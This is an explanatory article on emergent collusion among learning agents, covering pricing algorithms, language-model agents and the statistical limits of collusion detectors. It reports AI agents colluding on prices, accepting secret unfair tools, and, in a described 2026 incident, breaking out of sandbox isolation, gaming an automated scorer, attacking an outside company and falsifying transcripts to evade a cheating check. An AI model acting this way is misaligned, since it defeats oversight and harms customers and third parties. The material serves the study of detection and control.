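# Emergent collusion among learning agents and the detectors that miss it

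## What are a collusion detector, a scripted colluder and an emergent coalition?

Collusion is cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of somebody else. In a cartel, the textbook case, firms that ought to compete agree to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Computer scientists study collusion because software agents, programs that observe a situation and act in it toward some goal, now set prices and trade, and can end up colluding in ways that the people running the system never wanted. The agents that collude form a coalition. A collusion detector is a rule that turns what an overseer can observe of the agents into an alarm, and sometimes into a list of suspects. The overseer usually doesn't know which agents belong to the coalition or how many there are.

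A person can arrange collusion by writing it into a program or telling the agents to do it, but agents can also learn from experience, without anyone arranging it, that working together benefits them. Researchers have mostly built and scored their detectors for language-model agents on arranged collusion.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion between AI systems has no agreed definition. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) settle for "unwanted cooperation between AI systems" and explain why older tests for collusion are difficult to apply to AI. Intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm. Explicit collusion involves communication and tacit collusion does not, but the distinction blurs once agents can signal in ways that no person would recognise as communication. Members of a classic cartel are rivals who resist the temptation to undercut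 each other, whereas AI agents may never have been rivals and may simply share a goal that their operators would reject.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by its results. Each agent $i$ in a game has a utility $U^i$, a number for how well it does, and a joint policy is a complete set of rules by which all the agents choose their moves. A joint policy $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to another, $\pi$, if every member $j$ of a group of at least two colluders does better under $\pi'$, so that $U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)$, and every member $i$ of a group of victims does worse, so that $U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)$. It is strongly collusive if both policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its own policy alone. The definition deliberately leaves out secrecy and intent, because the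 victims lose as much either way.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, restate that definition but object that it assumes too much, because nobody knows whether a language model has a coherent utility, and an agent may be a colluder in one round and a victim in the next. They replace utilities with two conditions. The members of a group of two or more must have communicated with each other, possibly through intermediaries, and each must take an action that an outside party such as the system's operator classes as harmful. A stricter version also requires that the harmful action would not have happened without the messages. Rose and colleagues set that version aside because an overseer often cannot rerun events without the messages. As a result, a group that communicates and then does harm for unrelated reasons may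 count as colluding.

Suppose two shops let algorithms set their prices. The algorithms exchange no messages, but each can observe what the other charged yesterday, and over some months both settle on prices well above the competitive level. By the utility definition, this is weak collusion relative to competitive pricing, provided that the model of the market includes the customers as players. If the model represents them only as a demand curve, as economic models commonly do, it contains no player who is harmed. Strong collusion also requires an exact equilibrium, which a pair of learned pricing rules need not be. Rose and colleagues count "observing other agent's past actions" as communication, so posted prices are enough to meet their definition once somebody classes the high price as harmful. The two definitions give different results if neither shop can observe the other and both have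 bought the same software. Profits and losses are unchanged, so the utility definition still applies, but without communication this is coordination, not collusion, in Rose and colleagues' terms.

A real incident from 2026 is harder to classify. Agents that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) exploited a flaw in a package manager to open unmonitored channels to one another, then used them to coordinate an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. No agent lost anything by it, so there is no victim among the players under the utility definition. Rose and colleagues cite the incident for this reason. Their own definition counts it as collusion because the agents communicated and did harm. Adding Hugging Face to the game as a player with a utility but no moves would answer part of their objection by supplying a victim. But the utility definition also requires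 that the colluders gain, and nobody can confidently determine whether a language model has gained.

Other definitions of collusion use different criteria. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), a set of strategies is collusive if it relies on planned punishment of any agent that deviates and leaves third parties worse off than ordinary one-round equilibrium play would. A welfare function measures the effect on third parties, who need not be players in the game, so the two shops qualify whenever threats keep their prices up. A joint attack by agents that all want it to succeed would not qualify, however much damage it did, because those agents need no threats to cooperate. The definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) includes coordination without direct communication, but only if it is secret.

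An overseer who wants to be warned about both the shops and the attack needs to define collusion broadly, as two or more agents acting together in a way that harms others or undermines the system's purpose. Under this definition, communication and intent may be evidence of collusion but aren't required, so a detector that depends on either will miss collusion that lacks it.

### From fixed programs to colluders that adapt

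A fixed program does what its author wrote. A pricing script might contain the rule "charge 10; if the other shop goes below 10, charge 4 for the next five days", and anyone who reads the code has read the collusion. A learner starts without such a rule. Its designer supplies a set of possible actions, a reward (each day's profit, say) and a procedure for shifting toward whatever has paid. In Q-learning, a common choice in studies of pricing, the agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and after each step it corrects one entry:

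$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the situation that followed, $\eta$ is the size of the correction and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future. Nothing in the formula refers to a rival or an agreement. But if $s$ includes the other shop's last price, the table can come to encode the same retaliation that was written into the script. According to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, when Q-learners converge to collusion as the paper defines it, such punishments are implicit in their learned policies.

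Language-model agents are learners whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually stay fixed while they work, and people can steer the agents with a prompt. This makes several intermediate kinds of colluder possible.

| Colluder | What people specify | What the agents supply | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Every move | Nothing | Scripted |
| Told in a prompt | The goal, and usually that it is secret | Tactics and wording | Scripted (instructed) |
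| Goal trained into the weights | The goal, through chosen training examples | Tactics, with no prompt about collusion | Scripted in origin |
| Offered the means, free to refuse | The opportunity | The decision, often the tactics | Disputed |
| Reward alone | The reward and the setting | The collusion itself | Emergent |
| Trained against the detector | A reward that falls when the detector catches them | The disguise, and perhaps the collusion | Adaptive |

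Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built several of these on a single task, a simulated committee that discusses a case for four rounds and then votes between two options. Their instructed colluders receive a private brief to steer the group toward the worse option without anyone noticing. For the version in the weights, they fine-tuned a model on the instructed colluders' replies with the brief removed. The resulting agents pushed the same option under an ordinary honest prompt. "Scripted" is still the better word for these agents, because people chose the goal and the training examples came from instructed colluders.

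The dispute is about agents that are offered a chance to collude. In another version of the committee, the brief ends by telling each agent that going along is its own decision; 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, went further and gave no order to collude. In two four-player games, one a bluffing card game, they offered players either a secret channel to a partner or a supply of secret strategic hints. The standard offer openly described the tool as unfair to the others, refusal carried no penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

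Zeng and Rudzicz call this voluntary collusion, and the agents did choose to collude. But the experimenters invented the means and proposed the alliance, and the agents' choices depended on how the prompts were worded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer that mentioned unfairness but accepted the secret channel every time when the wording was neutral. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14% when the prompt no longer told it to maximise survival and points. The hints in the card game include an instruction not to challenge a partner's bluffs, so they are a script, whereas the secret channel leaves the agents to make their own plan.

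For judging a detector, a practical rule is to call collusion scripted if any text the agents received, or any example in their training for the task, describes it. A detector may score well on scripted collusion mainly because it has learned to recognise traces of that description. Both offer experiments count as scripted under this rule, although they do show something about what the models choose.

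Collusion is clearly emergent when agents learn it from reward alone. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Mibuari et al., 2022) describes pricing algorithms that learn collusive prices "through nothing more than profit feedback". This can happen without developers intending it.

Whether colluders adapt to a detector is a separate question from whether their collusion was scripted or emergent. A pricing learner may collude without any detector in its environment, and a team with a scripted goal may still learn to hide. Mohsin and Rahman told some of their colluders about the monitor and asked them to evade it, but that evasion was also scripted in the prompt. They leave agents trained to beat the monitor to future work. Such training may weaken the colluders. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in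 a market, in which a spoofer could adapt to evade successively refined detectors but became less effective as it did so.

### Detection as a statistical test

A collusion detector chooses between the null hypothesis, $H_0$, that nobody colludes and the alternative, $H_1$, that some group does. It computes a score from the available record and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An overseer may also need to know which agents are colluding, but identifying them is a further task. $H_1$ covers many possibilities, since even four agents can form eleven groups of two or more, and searching through them is a separate problem.

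The record may consist of actions such as votes and bids, prices, messages, or activations, which are a model's internal numerical states as it writes. The same collusion can look quite different in each. Rose and colleagues built a blackjack task in which one agent counts cards and hides the count in its table talk, using a code it agreed on privately with a partner, who sizes its bets accordingly. The messages can look like small talk even though the bets track the count. The usual tool for activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on them. It needs access to the internals of every agent, so it cannot be used on closed models that their owners offer only as an online service.

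$H_0$, the hypothesis that nobody colludes, needs to be defined as carefully as $H_1$. Mohsin and Rahman include under $H_0$ agents who coordinate honestly in a private channel, agents who receive the brief and refuse it, and agents who openly prefer the suspicious option. Quiet, unconnected agents are easier to distinguish from colluders, so a detector tested only against them will have a misleadingly low false-alarm rate.

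The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that raise an alarm, and recall is the share of colluding cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so recall can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. It is commonly reported at a 1% false-alarm rate. Recall also depends on which cases count as colluding. In the committee task, all the colluders voted for their target in only 412 of 1,000 attempts, and recall over those 412 measures something different from recall over all 1,000.

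Many papers report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn colluding case scores higher than a randomly drawn honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because it averages over every false-alarm rate, including rates of 30% or 60% that no overseer would tolerate. Mohsin and Rahman trained one probe to separate agents who had chosen to join the collusion from agents who had refused. On committee attempts it reached an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only 45% of them at 1% false alarms, because the few highest-scoring honest cases set the threshold and the remaining attempts scored below it. Measuring recall at such a low false-alarm rate takes many honest cases. A 1% limit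 allows 19 false alarms among 1,900 honest cases, but a single one among 80 already exceeds it.

Even 1% may be far too many. Suppose that 100 groups out of 100,000 collude, and that a detector has 90% recall at 1% false alarms. It catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest groups, which is 999. An investigator therefore faces 1,089 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 8%. In general, if a share $p$ of groups collude, recall is $r$ and the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the share of correct alarms is

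$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of flags that are correct to about 47%. Increasing recall to 100% while leaving the false-alarm rate at 1% raises that share only to 9%. When collusion is rare, nearly all the improvement has to come from flagging fewer honest agents.

Benchmarks hide this because collusion is common in them. The committee scenarios of Rose and colleagues have one honest run for each colluding run, and at that ratio about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC does not change with the ratio, so it does not reveal the problem.

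An overseer can measure the false-alarm rate on site by running the detector on ordinary traffic known to be honest. Measuring recall requires colluders, which are scarce outside the laboratory, so researchers usually create them by instructing agents to collude. A recall of 90% on these instructed colluders does not by itself show how well the detector would catch a coalition that formed because colluding increased its members' rewards.

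## How do learning agents come to collude without being told to?

The simplest coalition that forms through reward is a pair of pricing programs that follow the Q-learning rule given above. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello studied such pairs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), and many later experiments reuse their market. Like the two shops in the earlier example, the programs exchange no messages and see only past prices and their own profits.

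### How reward can hold a price up

In Calvano and colleagues' market a unit costs 1 to make. When both sellers charge about 1.47, neither could earn more in that round by changing its own price, so this is the competitive benchmark. A single owner of both shops would charge about 1.92. The learning is easiest to follow if the sellers can choose only between these two prices. The market's demand formula then gives a seller the following profit per round, for every 100 potential customers:

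| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 36.6 | 22.2 |

The low price earns a seller more in any single round, whatever its rival charges. Each seller's table has a separate entry for each price under each of the four combinations of prices the two sellers could have charged in the last round.

At first both sellers pick prices mostly at random, to learn which earn more. A rival choosing at random doesn't react to anything, so today's price has no effect on tomorrow's profit, and the low price earns more in every situation. Both tables therefore begin to rate 1.47 higher, and if learning stopped there, customers would pay that competitive price.

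Then the random trials become rarer. The rival's price now depends on its table, and therefore on what both sellers charged the round before. A seller's own price thus begins to influence the rival's next price. Suppose both happen to charge 1.92 two rounds in a row. Each collects 33.7 a round instead of 22.2, and the Q-learning rule raises the entry for charging 1.92 after a round of high prices. The entry for trying 1.92 after a round of low prices also rises, because it can lead back to the high ones.

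Sooner or later one seller tries a cut. It earns 36.6 and the other earns 11.8. The seller that lost out has an entry for this situation as well, and it favours 1.47, since staying high against a cheaper rival has paid badly. Both charge 1.47 in the next round and earn 22.2, after which both tables point back to 1.92. With a weight on the future of $\gamma = 0.9$, the two entries for the high-price situation settle near

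$$Q(\text{hold}) = \frac{33.7}{1-0.9} = 337, \qquad Q(\text{cut}) = 36.6 + 0.9 \times 22.2 + 0.9^2 \times 337 \approx 330$$

Holding the price is now more profitable than cutting it. A cut gains 2.9 immediately but loses 11.5 a round later, so any discount factor $\gamma$ above about a quarter deters it. The round at 1.47 works as a punishment, although the seller that imposes it is only choosing the action with the higher value in its table.

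Whether two sellers learn to charge 1.92 depends partly on luck. Always charging 1.47 is also stable, and the rule doesn't guarantee that they will reach the higher price. But Calvano and colleagues' learners, which had a finer choice of prices, did reach high prices. They punished price cuts for several rounds, less and less severely, before raising their prices again.

### High prices that nobody defends

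A high price doesn't prove that agents learned to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews a dispute over whether such results reflect coordination at all, since other researchers have produced seemingly collusive prices from learners that explored too little.

Suppose one of the same two sellers last tried a cut from the high price early on, when every cut led to low prices for good. The entry for cutting in its table is then $36.6 + 0.9 \times 222 \approx 236$, where 222 is the value of earning 22.2 forever. If the random trials end soon afterwards, nothing corrects that entry. The seller keeps charging 1.92 because the entry for doing so is higher, at 337, even if its rival has since settled on 1.92 whatever happens. Against that rival, a permanent cut would be worth 366.

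Researchers can test whether a threat of retaliation is keeping prices high by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching the other. If the rival also cuts its price and later returns to the high one, such a threat was keeping prices up. If the rival doesn't react, the first seller could have earned more by cutting its price but hadn't learned to. Calvano and colleagues found the first pattern. In the second, the sellers are barely coordinating, and more exploration would lead them to lower prices. Customers pay the same in both cases, and anyone who audits pricing algorithms has to consider both.

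### Language-model sellers

Q-learners need long and costly training, which was one reason to doubt that firms would use them to set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into the same two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, up to 100 rounds of history, and notes the agent had written to itself the round before. It didn't mention retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was a computer.

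Fish and colleagues tested two wordings of the prompt, with 21 runs of each, and prices rose above the competitive level of 1.47 under both. Agents given the first wording, which repeated that profit came first, earned close to what a monopolist would. Prices were lower under the second wording, which reminded agents that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. A repeat with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first wording, gave an average price of 1.79.

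These agents' weights were fixed, so anything they learned during a run was in the price history and their notes. Fish and colleagues used this to test whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They rewound the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence advising against a price war, and let it choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by about as much. The swap also erased the agent's other notes, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so this fear is probably one cause among several. The agents also tended to follow the competitor's last price up and down, which is consistent with reward and punishment, but simple imitation would produce the same pattern.

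None of the text these sellers received described collusion, so their collusion is emergent by the rule in the previous section. Its origin is less clear than that of the Q-learners' collusion. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that public documents on antitrust in the training data influence how such models set prices. A model may therefore have learned in training some of what a Q-learner has to learn in the market.

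In a double auction, language-model sellers kept their asking prices high only when they could message one another. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five sellers and five buyers, all language models, post offers over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. GPT-4.1 sellers that could message one another kept asking for more than 90, and their asking prices drew closer together. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than 90 after the first ten rounds.

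Buyers in this market could hold out for lower prices, however, and exchanging messages did little to help the sellers. The average trade price was 90.5 with messages and 87.7 without, with overlapping margins of error, and the sellers that exchanged messages made less total profit. The price rose much further, to 96.3, when a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to keep up their margins. It was almost the same, at 96.2, when an overseer also read the messages and threatened to revoke licences. With the overseer but without the executive's message, the price was 86.2.

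The choice of model matters too. Lee placed four sellers in a larger version of Calvano and colleagues' market, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning set to the minimum. The measure was the share of the gap between competitive profit $\pi^N$ and monopoly profit $\pi^M$ that the average seller captured:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Markets with only Claude sellers captured 79% on average over 20 runs, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets averaged −15%, and in 14 of their 20 runs prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers left. Something similar happened in four Gemini markets, where prices froze at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller had opened with. Those sellers earned less than half the competitive profit while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

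Mixing the models did not reliably protect customers. Sellers captured 92% in markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, and 2% in markets with one seller of each model, but neither result differed significantly from the unmixed markets after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures.

Lee's sellers also punished less than the textbook account suggests. In the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers answered about half of all new undercuts with a cut of their own. After that, Claude sellers did so only 18% of the time and Gemini sellers 22%. Sellers had an incentive to undercut, since dropping to 1.50 while the other three held the monopoly price would have raised a seller's profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. In many of these settled markets, forcing one seller to cut its price might reveal no threat of punishment behind the high price.

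### When the agents are on the same team

Rival sellers' prices can be compared with a competitive price, but agents on one team need a different benchmark. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks for which a computer can work out the best possible result. In one task, each agent acts for a software engineer and claims a job from a shared list. The team's score rises with each job claimed, more so for urgent ones, and falls with the cost of the work and with duplicate claims. Trying every combination of choices $x$ finds the best one, $x^*$.

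The team's regret is the amount by which it falls short, $F(x^*) - F(x)$, where $F$ is the sum of the agents' individual rewards $r_i$. An agent has a regret of its own, which is what it could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed fixed:

$$\delta_i(x) = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x)$$

Coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition members' average regret. If each member misses out on 1 point and each outsider on 4, the advantage is 3. Calculating it requires knowing who is in the coalition, so researchers can use it to measure collusion in an experiment but not to find colluders.

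Nakamura and colleagues then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without changing the prompts or hinting at what the channel was for. They ran 19 models on ten versions of the problem each, with and without the channel, and had another language model rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The ratings rose by 0.51 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the agents' choices showed no reliable change. Eleven of the 19 models showed a higher advantage, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance. In a longer test of GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30), but they had picked that model because its first result was large, and they call the finding exploratory.

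"Collusion on paper" describes agents that plan to collude in their messages but then often choose actions that don't serve the plan. Some of this looks like incompetence. Kimi K2 agents told to favour their coalition gained little even when they chose first, although better options were available.

With unchanged prompts, it is also unclear whether the messages were collusive at all. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues print, an agent tells its partner which job it wants, suggests others that would suit the partner and asks to avoid duplicates, as a considerate colleague might. On one of the three scales given to the rating model, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point is weak evidence of collusion.

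By the rule used here, collusion isn't scripted if no text described it, even when the experimenters built the channel that made it possible. But a private channel is hardly neutral. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to read their sellers' channel as "an implicit nudge" toward collusion, and Nakamura and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. Giving the same two agents an extra channel that everyone could read would help to separate these effects. A channel built by experimenters also makes collusion easier to detect, because the overseer knows where to look.

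### A channel that nobody provided

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents made the channel themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it after six days on OpenAI's premises.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI intended each to work in isolation. A fault in the test gave many of them impossible tasks. While looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, these agents found traces of one another. About 1,200 agents came to use a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They worked mostly on finding a general method of fooling the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which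 grew out of that work.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because they expected it to help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

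This account rests on unusually good records, about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw reasoning as well as the contents of the board. The investigators could not read them all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. The investigators also had no access to the main model involved, so they could not test how it would act if put back into the same situation. The written reasoning is good evidence of what the agents were working on, but somewhat weaker evidence of why. Fish and colleagues could check whether an agent's written reasoning affected its behavior by rewriting its notes and watching the price.

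The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has said separately that agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May. If sharing answers there raised their rewards, the agents may have learned to band together in training, much as the Q-learners learned to punish because it raised their profits. They may instead have worked it out afresh in July. Either way, the cooperation was emergent, since OpenAI had set out to keep the agents apart.

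### What no script had specified

The coalition on the message board kept growing, whereas experiments with scripted colluders usually fix the coalition before the run begins. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, and further batches arrived over the next days. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. A detector designed to find a small, constant group among mostly honest agents would have been unsuited to this case, because the colluders were the majority.

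The agents also organised themselves. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. The recipients often passed parts of these assignments on to others. Some agents acted as recruiters. The agents adopted shared signals for claiming work or calling a halt, although these didn't always prevent conflicts. Roles also appeared in Lee's markets, without any messages. Gemini sellers opened and settled at the highest prices, and the others priced a few cents below them.

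Those roles had unequal rewards. In the mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise the price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, the other two models that colluded. On the message board, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressured them to take part. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition requires every colluder to gain, but these agents lost when judged by their own test scores, so a detector that looks for suspicious individual success would miss them.

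No one had asked the agents to hide what they did, either. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and some developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. METR found small falsifications, mostly obvious trial runs, in about 7% of the transcripts, and could not rule out having missed subtler ones. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade.

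## Can audits built on the textbook cartel recognise collusion that pricing algorithms learn?

In economics textbooks, a cartel keeps its price above the competitive level by threatening any member that undercuts the others with a price war that would cost it more than it gained. Economists have usually treated this threat as essential to collusion. On this view, if prices stay high without one, some seller must be failing to maximise its profit, which is a mistake rather than collusion.

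Learned behaviour only sometimes fits this picture. The previous section described sellers that kept prices high because they had never learned that a price cut would be profitable. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) looked for credible threats, meaning threats that a seller would rationally carry out, among pairs of pricing policies that had trained together, and found none. An economist could still attribute such cases to poor optimisation, but that explanation is harder to apply to a market where prices stay high although neither seller makes threats or mistakes.

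### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a market. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and customers buy a fixed total amount whatever the price. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and the two split them if their prices are equal. The possible prices are $k$ evenly spaced values from $1/k$ to 1, with $k$ at least 20. A monopolist would therefore charge 1, while competition would push the price down to $2/k$ or less. Each seller can see the probabilities its rival assigned to the possible prices in each past round.

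Their argument depends on regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by charging the best single price throughout. If $p_t$ is the seller's price in round $t$, $q_t$ its rival's and $u$ the resulting profit, regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p, q_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t, q_t)$$

A no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks toward zero no matter how the rival behaves. Several standard learning methods have this property, and a firm that used one would seem to be doing nothing wrong.

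Suppose the first firm installs such an algorithm. The second firm draws a new price uniformly at random from the whole range every day and ignores its rival's prices, so it cannot be threatening anyone. The learner faces the same odds each day and must settle on the best price against them. A price $p$ wins the customers about $1-p$ of the time, for an average profit of $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The learner therefore charges half the monopoly price. The random seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 1/4. With very fine price steps, the learner earns 1/4 a day on average and the random seller earns 1/8. Customers pay 3/8 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

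Random pricing is crude, and a second firm that tries to make money should do at least as well. If its average profit is $c$ a round, it must charge at least $c/2$ in at least a share $c/2$ of the rounds. The learner could then have earned at least $c^2/8$ a round by charging $c/2$ throughout. The no-regret guarantee means that it earns roughly that or more, so both firms profit from the high prices.

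The random seller could still do better, so its strategy may be a mistake. To rule this out, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give the first firm an algorithm that meets a stricter standard, no swap regret (explained below). Against such an algorithm, even the best strategy earns almost no more per round than a well-chosen fixed distribution of prices. The algorithm is also close to the best possible reply to that distribution. Neither firm can gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm, so neither is making a mistake. In calculations for up to 200 price steps, the average price is about $2/e$, or 74%, of the monopoly price.

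The proofs guarantee much smaller fractions than that, and a market where demand never shrinks favours high prices. The result also depends on the two firms behaving differently. If both use one of the common no-regret methods, prices fall to the competitive level.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use "without threats" to mean that neither algorithm explicitly encodes a threat. The learner would still lower its prices if the second firm began to undercut it every day, which is why constant undercutting is unprofitable. One could call this a punishment, but the learner follows prices down in any market, including competitive ones, so a regulator that banned the response would also ban much of ordinary competition.

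### Comparing prices with a competitive model

An auditor who sees only market data can check whether the prices look like those of competitors. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) assumes that the auditor observes both sellers' prices and any outside shocks to demand, but not the sellers' private information about demand. The auditor fits a demand model, choosing the parameters that bring the observed prices as close as possible to a competitive equilibrium. The residual $\hat\epsilon_j$ measures how far the prices in round $j$ still are from that equilibrium.

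Real competitors make errors, so residuals alone prove nothing. Hespanhol and Aswani assume that competitors' errors follow a known family of distributions, which is exponential in their experiments, with an unknown mean. The test statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the $N$ residuals, $\hat F_N$, and the fitted exponential curve, $\bar F_N$:

$$D^* = \max_d \bigl|\hat F_N(d) - \bar F_N(d)\bigr|$$

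If $D^*$ reaches a threshold that depends on $N$, the auditor rejects competition.

Hespanhol and Aswani tried the test on two simulated sellers with hand-coded behaviour. The competing sellers set prices at a chosen random distance from equilibrium, and the colluding sellers maximised their combined profit. With 50 observations, $D^*$ was 0.089 for the competitors and 0.301 for the colluders, against a threshold of 0.150. The test cleared the competitors at all eight sample sizes from 10 to 500, and it missed the colluders only with 10 observations. But they ran each case only once at each sample size, which is far too few runs to estimate a false-alarm rate. They left testing on sellers that learn to collude to future work.

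Such sellers might well escape, because the test checks the shape of the residuals and ignores their size. The colluders' residuals averaged more than 3, over sixty times the 0.05 built into the competitors' errors, but this difference has no effect on $D^*$ because the auditor estimates the mean from the same data. A learned cartel would pass if its departures from equilibrium happened to look exponential, and an honest learner that tries random prices could fail because its errors have some other shape.

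### Auditing regret

An auditor can test for collusion by measuring a seller's regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned at other prices if its rival's prices had stayed the same. In the two-price market of the previous section, a seller that charges 1.92 while its rival does the same earns 33.7 a round. It would have earned 36.6 at 1.47, so its regret is 2.9 a round. The test needs no theory of how the sellers collude, because the regret is the same whether the seller kept its price high because it had learned that its rival would retaliate or because of an out-of-date table entry.

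Ordinary regret is too lenient a test, though. Suppose two shops with no costs compete for one customer a day, who buys from the cheaper shop and tosses a coin if they tie. Over eight days both shops charge 8 once, 4 once, 2 twice and 1 four times, matching each other every day. Each expects to earn 10. Neither could have earned as much by keeping to a single price. A shop would win the customer once at just under 8, twice at just under 4, four times at just under 2 and every day at just under 1, earning about 8 in each case. So neither shop has any regret, yet either could have nearly doubled its profit by cutting every price by a penny.

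Swap regret catches these shops. It compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned under the best rule $\sigma$ for replacing each price it charged with another:

$$R_T^{\text{swap}} = \max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\sigma(p_t), q_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t, q_t)$$

For each shop it comes to almost 10.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) and Chassang and Ortner (2023) proposed swap regret, also called calibrated regret, as a sign of collusion. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the main justification is a theorem that two sellers' average price converges to the competitive price if both sellers' swap regret per round goes to zero. Hartline and colleagues turned this into a statistical audit of the data that pricing algorithms collect, and a 2025 follow-up tests a "pessimistic" version of the same quantity. The theorem covers both hand-written and learned strategies, but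 it doesn't measure how well the audit performs on either. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the learning algorithms studied in each earlier paper and gives none for the 2024 audit.

The auditor must estimate profits at prices the seller never charged, which requires knowing costs and demand. The audit must also cover every seller. In the market with the random seller, an authority that inspected only the learner's software would clear the market, because the learner would pass. The random seller would fail, because it earns 1/8 a round and could have earned almost 1/2 by always charging just under the learner's price. Even a full audit could lead an authority to accuse an innocent firm, since a shop that forgets to update its prices can have high regret without colluding.

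### Auditing the designers' choices

Carissimo and colleagues focus on the people who set up the algorithms rather than on the prices. In their meta-game, each of two designers chooses three settings for a Q-learner: the size of its corrections $\eta$, its weight on the future $\gamma$, and the share $\varepsilon$ of rounds in which it tries a random price. The learners then compete for 40,000 rounds. A designer's payoff is the average profit over all the rounds, including the early ones when the learner knows little.

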